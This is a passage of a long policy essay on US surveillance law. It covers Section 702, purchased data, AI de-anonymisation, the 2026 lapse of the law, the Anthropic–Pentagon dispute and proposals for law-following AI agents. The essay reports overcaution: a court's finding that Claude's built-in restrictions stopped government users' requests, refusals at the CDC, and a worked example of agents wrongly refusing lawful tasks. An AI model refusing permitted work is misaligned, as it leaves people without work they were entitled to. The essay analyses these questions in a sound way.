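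The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) says that the new ruling concerned a different FBI tool, similar to the one the Bureau had switched off, that the FBI apparently used it with the Justice Department's approval, and that the CIA had a similar tool. This account relies on press reports about a secret opinion. The public accounts also leave unclear how the new tools relate to the rebuilt participants filter, which PCLOB says follows the rules. Elizabeth Goitein, also of the Brennan Center, told The American Prospect that the tools let FBI staff choose from lists of foreigners and Americans who had been in contact with targets, but she did not know exactly how they made the selection. In a letter that spring, Senator Ron Wyden wrote that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal. The opinion was still secret in late November, when EPIC sued to obtain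 it.

### What the filter does to the published counts

The FBI's published totals of US-person query terms for 2024 and 2025 are minimum figures, because they leave out searches run through the filter before the Bureau rebuilt it. Goitein's organisation makes this criticism in Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which calls the true totals unknown. Before the March ruling became public, the organisation warned that other agencies might have similar tools.

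The error affects earlier years too, because the filter dates from 2014. If agents had used it about as often each year, the fall in the totals would still be real. But in April 2024 Congress made ordinary US-person queries more trouble to run, while the filter still needed no forms. Some agents may have switched to the filter, perhaps without realising that it mattered. No records show how many did.

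The rise from 2024 to 2025 is also hard to interpret. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November, so the old filter was available for less than three months of the 2025 period. After the FBI rebuilt it, each use counted toward the total. Some of the increase may come from better counting, although other uncounted tools would have had the opposite effect.

The compliance rate has the same problem, because a search that broke the rules could not lower it if nobody recognised the search as a query. If agencies let models search by meaning and keep the current definitions, the published number of queries could fall towards zero while analysts learn more about Americans than before.

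### Data the government buys

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a telephone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Federal agencies believe these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to produce records, so they buy similar information, collected by phone apps, from data brokers without a warrant. Patel describes this practice in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

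The purchases appear to be large, though the Defense Department has not disclosed how large. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day, some of which show people's browsing histories. A bill to end such purchases passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate.

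A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies requires extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data, but lets each agency decide which data is sensitive. An agency has to consider, for example, whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans. The policy does not define "substantial", and it does not list location data as sensitive.

Sellers often remove names from such data, but this protects people less than it seems to. Geist (2026), in *Is Data De-Identification Dead?*, describes how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records in 1997 by matching hospital data that had no names or addresses with public voter rolls. Three years later she showed that ZIP code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans.

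A few details can often identify a person because they combine in so many ways. The 365 birthdays, 80 possible ages and two genders make 58,400 combinations. As a rough estimate, if a ZIP code's 10,000 residents were spread evenly across them, each resident would have about an 84 percent chance of having a unique combination. Each further detail, such as a job or a daily bus route, makes it less likely that two residents match.

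Sweeney needed two tables with columns in common, but language models can also work from ordinary writing. In a 2024 study described by Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a Reddit post whose writer complained about always having to wait for a "hook turn" at a junction. The model correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Patel cites later studies in which AI agents matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

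These results do not show that a model can identify everyone. "Hook turn" is an unusually helpful clue, and the interview study identified only some participants. An agency that ran the same methods on millions of people would also get many false matches, and it might not know which ones were false. The risk is greatest for people who have written a lot online, have unusual jobs, or have records in several sources that an agency can compare.

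Agencies can make such comparisons with data they already buy and collect. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that a model could infer that someone belonged to a particular mosque from details that might each mean little alone. The details he listed were visits to the mosque's website, reactions to its social media posts and the location of the person's phone during services.

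When the buyer is a foreign country, the government accepts that removing names does not necessarily make data anonymous. The Justice Department's 2025 rules on selling Americans' data to countries it considers hostile generally do not exempt data just because the seller has removed the names, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor*. It is hard to see why the same data would be anonymous when an American agency buys it.

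### Collection that no court reviews

Section 702 would be a poor way to watch American protesters in general. It covers only people in contact with foreign targets, so a model could find the student only because the cousin was a target. The FBI also receives the raw messages of only about 3 percent of those targets. For reasons like these, a full PCLOB board unanimously called the programme a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent" in 2014.

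That reassurance does not apply to bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, which can start without a target. In a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The CIA has collected financial records in bulk, including those of Americans. Patel thinks the order almost certainly brings in far more data than Section 702, though the government publishes no totals.

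The agencies' rules for this data resemble those for Section 702. Both set similar time limits and hide names, but the rules for this data are generally weaker, and no court approves them. The FBI has no specific query rules when it searches the data for an American, and needs only a "valid purpose" that complies with the law. If a president wanted an AI system to search this data for opponents, the president's own appointees would have written the rules and could change them.

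One NSA system could automatically search Section 702 data for the identifiers of people targeted under the executive order, without checking that each search met the Section 702 test. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so a search for someone properly targeted under the order could still fail that test. Government lawyers told the FISA Court that internal policies kept the NSA's actual targets within FISA's narrower definition. They also said that suspending the automatic searches would "significantly degrade" the agency's reports. In March 2025 the court replied that the evidence did not fully support their conclusion and asked for more, but it did not stop the searches.

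### What the public knows about current use

In May 2026 the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The department's chief technology officer said no further restriction was needed because the law and Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Patel replies that the government doesn't consider it mass domestic surveillance when it buys commercial data or collects Americans' messages along with foreigners'.

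The public does not know whether any agency has used a language model on Section 702 messages. Congress has passed no rules on the subject, and if the FISA Court has considered it, its analysis is classified. Patel's account of what a model could do to the rules is a forecast, and she cites no confirmed case of an agency using one to find an American in intercepted messages. But the NSA already had sophisticated tools for searching and analysing messages by 2013, and it would be surprising if it had ignored the models that came later.

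The general rules on AI in national security lack detail. In June 2026 President Trump withdrew President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying framework. The replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law, and leaves the specifics to a framework due that September. Patel thinks Biden's version was better, but that it relied almost entirely on agencies to supervise themselves and did not address AI's effect on masking or queries either.

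Wyden has warned that several administrations have relied on a secret legal interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that this interpretation is separate from the ruling on filtering tools. Nothing public indicates whether it concerns AI.

### Rewriting the rules

One reply to Patel is that the rules can change. If the current rules depend on someone typing a name, Congress or the FISA Court could write new ones that depend on why the agency is searching, what the software returns, or which data it can reach. The participants filter gives this reply some support. After the Justice Department decided that using the filter was a query, the FBI rebuilt it within the year to prompt users for reasons and keep records.

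Goitein favours a rule based on purpose. She told The American Prospect that "query" should cover any search meant to find or open information about an American, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". This would cover the participants filter and an analyst who asked a model which Americans were planning to demonstrate. It might not help the student, because the analyst who asked who was organising a protest at a consulate might honestly have expected the answer to be a foreign agent. A less honest analyst could give the same explanation, and reviewers would have to judge it from a sentence in a log.

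Under a rule based on output, the software would withhold any answer that identified an American until somebody approved its release. The analyst's purpose would no longer matter, so this rule fits the student's case better. But the software would have to determine who was American, which FBI staff have often got wrong when labelling their own queries. It would also have to withhold descriptions, since "the engineering student who booked the buses" might be enough to identify someone without a name.

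Limits on access would protect the student most reliably. If the model could read only the messages in one open investigation, it could not search everybody's messages for organisers. Congress could also require a court's permission before any person or program read the contents of an American's messages. But messages do not arrive labelled by nationality, so software would have to examine them to sort them. Agencies also want AI to find connections that no investigator had thought to look for, and these limits would make that harder. An agency might then miss a bomb plot, and Congress would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

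Courts disagree about how the Fourth Amendment applies to searches of messages the government has already collected, and this affects how well any new rule would work. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the Section 702 database is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting the messages (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Security Without a Blank Check*, 2026). The FISA Court instead judges whether the programme as a whole is reasonable. Privacy groups prefer the appeals court's approach because it led a district judge to require warrants for US-person queries. But under that approach, courts would have to decide what counts as a search when AI is used and nobody has entered a name. The FISA Court's approach avoids that question and would let a judge consider at each yearly review what a model can do with the data, provided the government explained it fully.

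For a new rule to work, someone would also have to notice when the next tool bypassed it. The participants filter was just a drop-down menu, but Justice Department lawyers did not find it until ten years after the FBI introduced it.

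## Whether overseers can act against a president

The Justice Department lawyers who found the participants filter answer to the Attorney General, whom the president can dismiss. That hardly mattered in this case because no president had a stake in the filter, though it would have mattered a great deal if the White House had ordered the searches. An overseer who wants to restrain a president has to keep the job, find out what the agencies are doing and persuade a court or Congress to act, and a president has some influence over each of these steps.

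### Dismissals and what followed

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, four days after taking office. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. That September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. Trump could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later, so a president who ignores the rule faces little consequence.

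Two of the three Democrats dismissed from PCLOB, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, also sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's searches of phone records in 2009 while on the FISA Court, ruled in May 2025 that Congress had meant the board to be independent, so the president could not dismiss its members at will. An appeals court suspended his ruling in July, and *Slaughter* has since made their argument much harder to win. The board has one member, two short of a quorum, so it cannot adopt reports, which is why the report on Section 702 came from its staff.

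Inspectors general's offices have continued to report problems in the executive branch despite the dismissals. In October 2025 the Justice Department's office published its review of the FBI's queries and would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". The Defense Department's inspector general was among those dismissed, but in December the office, under an acting head, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by using Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss planned air strikes.

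Congress had asked for both of those reviews. An inspector general who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may be slower to open an inquiry that nobody requested, and an inquiry that never starts leaves no record. So the reports show that the offices still work, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone would look for an abuse the president wanted to hide.

### The unpublished opinion

The executive branch also decides what is secret, which gives it some control over what its overseers can tell the public. By law, the government must review significant FISA Court opinions and publish what it can within 180 days. It had until 13 September to do this for the opinion of 17 March 2026, in which the judge objected to the agencies' filtering tools. The job falls to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory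 Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The opinion had still not appeared by 4 December, according to a news article published that day, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Congress received the opinion in April, so the secrecy mainly affects what members can say about it. At the end of that month, Senator Ron Wyden agreed to support a short extension of Section 702. In return, he got the Senate intelligence committee's leaders, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, to press for the opinion's publication, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). On the same day, Cotton warned Wyden on the Senate floor of "consequences" for "distorting highly classified material", The Intercept (2026) reported.

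Cotton and Warner asked for the opinion by 15 May, but the administration did not comply. Wyden then wrote a classified description of the court's findings and left it in the Senate's secure reading room. In a public letter of 3 June, Wyden (2026) urged senators to read it before voting. Any senator could therefore learn what the court had found, but could not describe it to constituents when explaining a vote.

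The promises continued in July, when Attorney General Todd Blanche was asked in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the deadline and answered "Yes", according to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io article that draws on reporting by WIRED. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation, and the names of the officials responsible, by 6 November. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct.

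A less sinister explanation for the delay is that the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling and may not want to publish findings it hopes to overturn. Slow releases are also not new. The April 2022 opinion on the FBI's searches stayed secret for thirteen months under President Biden. But Congress added the deadline in 2024, and the current administration met it, or came very close, in 2025. ODNI (2025) released the court's March 2025 opinion on 12 September, so the government can evidently do the work in about six months. Because of the delay, the public has been unable to read the most recent ruling on Section 702 while Congress has spent most of 2026 arguing about the law.

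The arrangement is more awkward because Trump has also put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, according to an October 2026 report in the *Washington Examiner*. If the FISA Court found that an agency had misused AI to search Americans' messages, Clayton would be responsible for publishing the ruling while also leading the president's work on AI.

The Senate can vote to publish classified information over a president's objection, but nothing public suggests that its intelligence committee has started this procedure for the March opinion. The committee's leaders asked the administration to act but took no action themselves when it did not.

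### Why so few people can sue

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which means the person must show an injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling could put it right. The dismissed officials met this test easily because they had lost their jobs. People under secret surveillance usually can't meet it, as the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* shows.

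Amnesty International and a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners sued on the day Section 702 became law in 2008. Their work involved calls and emails to people abroad whom the government had good reason to watch. An appeals court let the case go ahead because their fear of surveillance was reasonable. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the harm had to be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on a series of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the FISA Court's approval, and succeed in collecting the contacts' messages. Those messages would also have to include some of the plaintiffs' own.

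Some of the plaintiffs had paid for flights to talk to people in person. Alito replied that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they cannot show is coming. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought it very likely that the government would intercept at least some of their messages, and pointed out that courts often act on harms that are only likely.

The majority also rejected the idea of having the government tell the judge privately whether it was watching the plaintiffs. It reasoned that a terrorist could sue and see whether the judge let the case continue to learn whether he was under surveillance. This is a real problem, but the Court's solution lets the government withhold the evidence a plaintiff needs.

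Even plaintiffs with standing may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the justices accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked like a military secret.

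The state secrets privilege ended the most promising challenge to Section 702 since *Clapper*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that its internet traffic was so large and widespread that the NSA must be copying some of it. In 2017 an appeals court accepted that this was enough to let the case proceed. The same court dismissed the case in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the collection worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023.

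In *Clapper*, Alito said that the ruling did not put Section 702 beyond challenge, because the government had to notify defendants when it used evidence from the surveillance against them. But prosecutors had not been giving that notice when Section 702 surveillance had led them to other evidence, and the Justice Department changed its practice only later in 2013. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident accused of trying to support terrorists, had already pleaded guilty when the government notified him in 2014. His case led to the 2025 ruling that searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications generally requires a warrant.

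Criminal cases therefore let judges examine the programme, but only when the government chooses to prosecute. A president could use the programme to get information about opponents without ever putting anyone on trial. As a post in Techdirt's *Section 702 stories* points out, people whose messages the FBI has read have very few ways of finding out.

Public-records law avoids part of this difficulty, because anyone whose request an agency refuses or ignores can sue. EPIC sued for the March opinion on 24 November 2026, after the Office of the Director of National Intelligence failed to answer an October request. Judges rarely overrule the executive about classification, though the missed deadline may help EPIC.

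### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress does not need standing or permission to restrain a president, and in 2026 it could do so simply by failing to pass a bill. Section 702 has always had an expiry date, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. Earlier renewals lasted more than five years (Marquis, 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*), but RISAA renewed it for only two, until 20 April 2026.

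Republicans controlled both chambers, and Trump wanted a renewal without changes. Republican defections still defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one in April, Michigan Public reported. Congress extended the law by ten days and then by another 45. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate would not take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Many House Democrats were unwilling to give this administration the power at all. CQ-Roll Call (2026) reported that some who had voted for RISAA now opposed a renewal without changes, partly because the administration had dismantled oversight. Dismissing the overseers did hurt the administration politically, but only after more than a year.

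By early June, a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement looked possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) recounts that Pulte was known for using his housing post to attack people the president saw as enemies. The director helps write the rules for Section 702 and certifies the surveillance to the court. Democrats who had long supported the programme said they would not renew it while Pulte was the president's choice, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said "we don't need a weaponized DNI".

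Seven Senate Republicans also voted to block debate on a renewal (Bullis, 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). On 11 June Trump nominated Clayton, then a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while". The law lapsed the next day. In *From Record-Breaking Shutdowns to Blocking FISA and the NDAA* (2026), the Senate Republican Leader's office accused Democrats of using a temporary appointment as an excuse. That is unfair, since a few months under the wrong director could do a lot of damage, but the warrant dispute alone had not been enough to make Democrats let the law expire.

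Collection continued after Section 702 expired because Congress had provided that any "order, authorization, or directive" in force at that point would last until its own expiry date. The FISA Court had given its yearly approval in March, about a month before the law was first due to expire, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies keep their protection from lawsuits during this period and that the court can still compel them to cooperate. The fine for refusing is $250,000 a day. The court reached a similar conclusion in 2008, in a dispute over orders that the government had given a company before an earlier surveillance law expired.

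Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a horrific risk, but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid. Two days after the lapse, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the threat level was the highest it had ever been. The agencies still had the same legal power to collect intelligence, so it is hard to see how the lapse could have raised the threat level that quickly.

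### What an expiry date can do

Justice Gorsuch worried in *Slaughter* that the veto makes it hard for Congress to take a power back from a president. But if the power has an expiry date, the president needs a new law to keep it. Either chamber can refuse to pass that law, and in the Senate 41 members can usually block it. Wyden could bargain for the release of the opinion only because the government needed the Senate to act by midnight.

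The phone records programme shows what an expiry date can achieve. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and Congress banned bulk collection the next day. The wider power to demand business records lapsed again in March 2020, and this time Congress did not renew it, though it remained available for investigations that had already begun.

Section 702's expiry date has had less effect because the court's approval lasts a year, and surveillance can continue under it after the law lapses. The government chooses when to apply for that approval, so it can make sure most of the year remains when the law expires. Legislators who let the law lapse are blamed immediately, but any limit on the surveillance takes effect months later, and by then they may have changed their minds.

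If nothing changes by March, the agencies will have to use ordinary FISA orders for most of this collection, which would end the programme in its present form. Seeking an order for every target they had in 2025 would mean about 31,800 applications for each of the court's eleven judges. Many targets, such as a foreign businessman who merely has useful information, would not qualify as agents of a foreign power.

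On 6 June Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggesting that the administration, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Two of the senators responsible for checking the president's surveillance powers were, in effect, inviting him to replace a law that Congress had declined to renew. An order could expand collection abroad, where FISA mostly does not apply. If it also authorised wiretapping inside the United States that FISA requires a court to approve, it would revive George W. Bush's claim that a president can override the statute.

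Congress could also avoid an open debate by attaching Section 702 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes every year. Members cannot amend the final text that negotiators from the two chambers agree on, so anyone who objected to Section 702 would have to vote against the whole bill. Congress used the same annual bill to extend Section 702 for four months in December 2023. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described the plan to Politico in November 2026. The heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA also wrote to Congress that month asking it to restore the law.

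In late October, neither chamber's version of the bill contained a renewal. By 18 November the negotiators had not settled whether to add one, and no later account of their talks had been published by 4 December. Privacy groups oppose adding one. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) sets out the objections of a coalition of 27 organisations, which wants an open debate and a vote on reforms.

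### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, supports Section 702 and is in line to chair the committee. He wants Congress to renew the law before the new members arrive because he expects "a very different 702" if it waits. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports Wyden as saying that he had never felt so close to real reform. The two disagree about whether to wait, but both expect the election to change the law. This is good evidence that voters can affect surveillance policy even when most of the facts are secret.

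If the old Congress does not act, the new one will have about ten weeks before the court's approval runs out. Trump could veto a bill that required warrants, but he would then lose the programme. His position would be much stronger if a renewal passed in December, since he could veto any later attempt to restrict the programme. The defence bill may therefore matter more to the outcome than the lapse in June did.

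A change of majority would also put Democrats in charge of the committees that can demand documents and testimony. In April 2019, after winning the House in an earlier election, they subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn. The administration told him not to appear, and the dispute was in the courts for two years. He testified in June 2021, when Trump was no longer president.

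## Whether AI companies and AI models can refuse government orders

A president who replaces officials with AI no longer needs their cooperation, but still needs a company to supply the AI. The company might refuse to supply it, and the AI model might refuse to follow orders.

Telephone companies faced a similar choice after September 2001. The NSA needed their help to collect calls, emails and phone records for Stellarwind, as it had once needed the telegraph companies for SHAMROCK. Most of the companies it approached agreed without a court order, relying on letters in which officials said that the president had authorised the collection and that it was lawful. Qwest, the main telephone company in much of the western United States, declined. According to *USA Today*'s 2006 report on the phone records, Qwest's lawyers wanted the NSA to go to the FISA Court first, but the agency refused.

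Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, later said the government had punished the company by withholding contracts. He made this claim while fighting insider trading charges, and he never proved it. A jury convicted him of insider trading. Qwest's refusal seems to have kept its customers' records out of the programme, but the NSA continued it with the other companies.

Customers filed about 40 lawsuits over the surveillance. The 2008 law that created Section 702 required judges to dismiss such a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on the government's written assurances. A federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuits in 2009. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that helping with a legally doubtful programme was safer than refusing.

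### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used a special version, Claude Gov, on terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department raised no security objection to these terms at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

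In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a requirement for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address".

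Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

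Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

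Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

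Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law that Congress wrote to prevent sabotage by an "adversary". The government relied entirely on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the department was running it. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model, which they would have been unlikely to do if they suspected the company of sabotage.

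Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. It set aside orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case under a 2018 law about security risks in government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also said that overly constrained models could cause important operations to fail by "shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It rejected the retaliation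 claim because it concluded that the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers a risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the system. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully control, with no bad motive required, so a restriction stated openly in a contract could count. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that on the majority's reading, ordinary licence terms could get a supplier excluded.

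The majority's concern that Claude could decline tasks had better support than its concern that Anthropic could interfere in an operation. A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, and that training stays in the model wherever it runs. However, the best-known refusals provide little evidence about Claude Gov, because they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

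Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The government appealed Lin's March order in April. A higher court paused that appeal to wait for the Washington case, and the appeal remained open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is not in force.

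### What other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon had little trouble finding replacements. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, and that Michael said there had been minimal disruption. Anthropic's refusal therefore made the department spend some months changing suppliers but did not leave it without AI.

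OpenAI's agreement allowed "all lawful purposes" but also listed laws and policies that the department would follow. After public criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it had added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covered tracking people with commercially purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety controls and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed these controls as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's employees.

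As written, OpenAI's surveillance term was close to the one the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping, and its rule on purchased data was more specific than much of existing law. The term's weakness is the word "intentionally". The government calls its collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 incidental, so it could argue that analysing those messages does not violate the term.

Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Information, a technology news site, the contract says that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A statement of intended use does little to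 restrict a customer if the supplier cannot enforce it.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's main argument is that voters chose the president, not Amodei. Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" wanted to control military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael's best example was a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic suggested that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which a commander under attack should not have to do.

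A restriction agreed in advance is different from a veto during an operation, though. The department knew Anthropic's terms when it bought Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Companies often turn down customers. The government's objection is strongest when it has no alternative supplier, and in 2026 it had several.

The promise to use AI only lawfully also depends on who interprets the law. Executive branch lawyers usually do so first, and their opinions may stay secret. In 2001 they approved Stellarwind. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a supplier would have had no ground to object, and probably would not have known there was anything to object to.

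Anthropic's terms had a similar weakness because the restrictions in Claude Gov's usage policy were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the software recorded for them. If an analyst had used Claude to sort through Americans' messages, the company would have found out only if somebody told it. A supplier in this position can refuse to sign a contract, but it can do very little after signing.

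The designation may also discourage other companies from refusing, even if Anthropic wins in the end. Anthropic said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a loss few suppliers could afford. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

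### How a law-following model would work

A refusal built into the model would not depend on the supplier finding out about misuse. In the law review article *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers train AI agents to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their user and indifferent to the law.

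Suppose a White House aide tells an AI agent at the IRS to audit twenty people who gave money to the president's opponent. John Dean asked for such audits in 1972. Before acting, the agent would have to work out which laws apply, how sure it is that the order breaks one, and whose reading of the law to accept.

Federal law contains far too many rules for an AI agent to treat every possible breach as a reason to stop. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that agents follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The audit order is an easy case, because a 1998 statute makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. An order to buy the donors' location data would be much harder to refuse, because agencies maintain that such purchases are legal.

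An AI agent that stops whenever it has a slight doubt would be useless. For example, an agency's agents might carry out a million tasks a day, 100 of them illegal. If they recognised 95 percent of the illegal tasks and wrongly objected to 1 percent of the lawful ones, they would stop 95 illegal tasks and about 10,000 lawful ones. The agency would soon demand a less sensitive model. Requiring agents to refuse only serious offences would reduce the false alarms. Sending doubtful cases to a person would too, but it would matter who that person works for.

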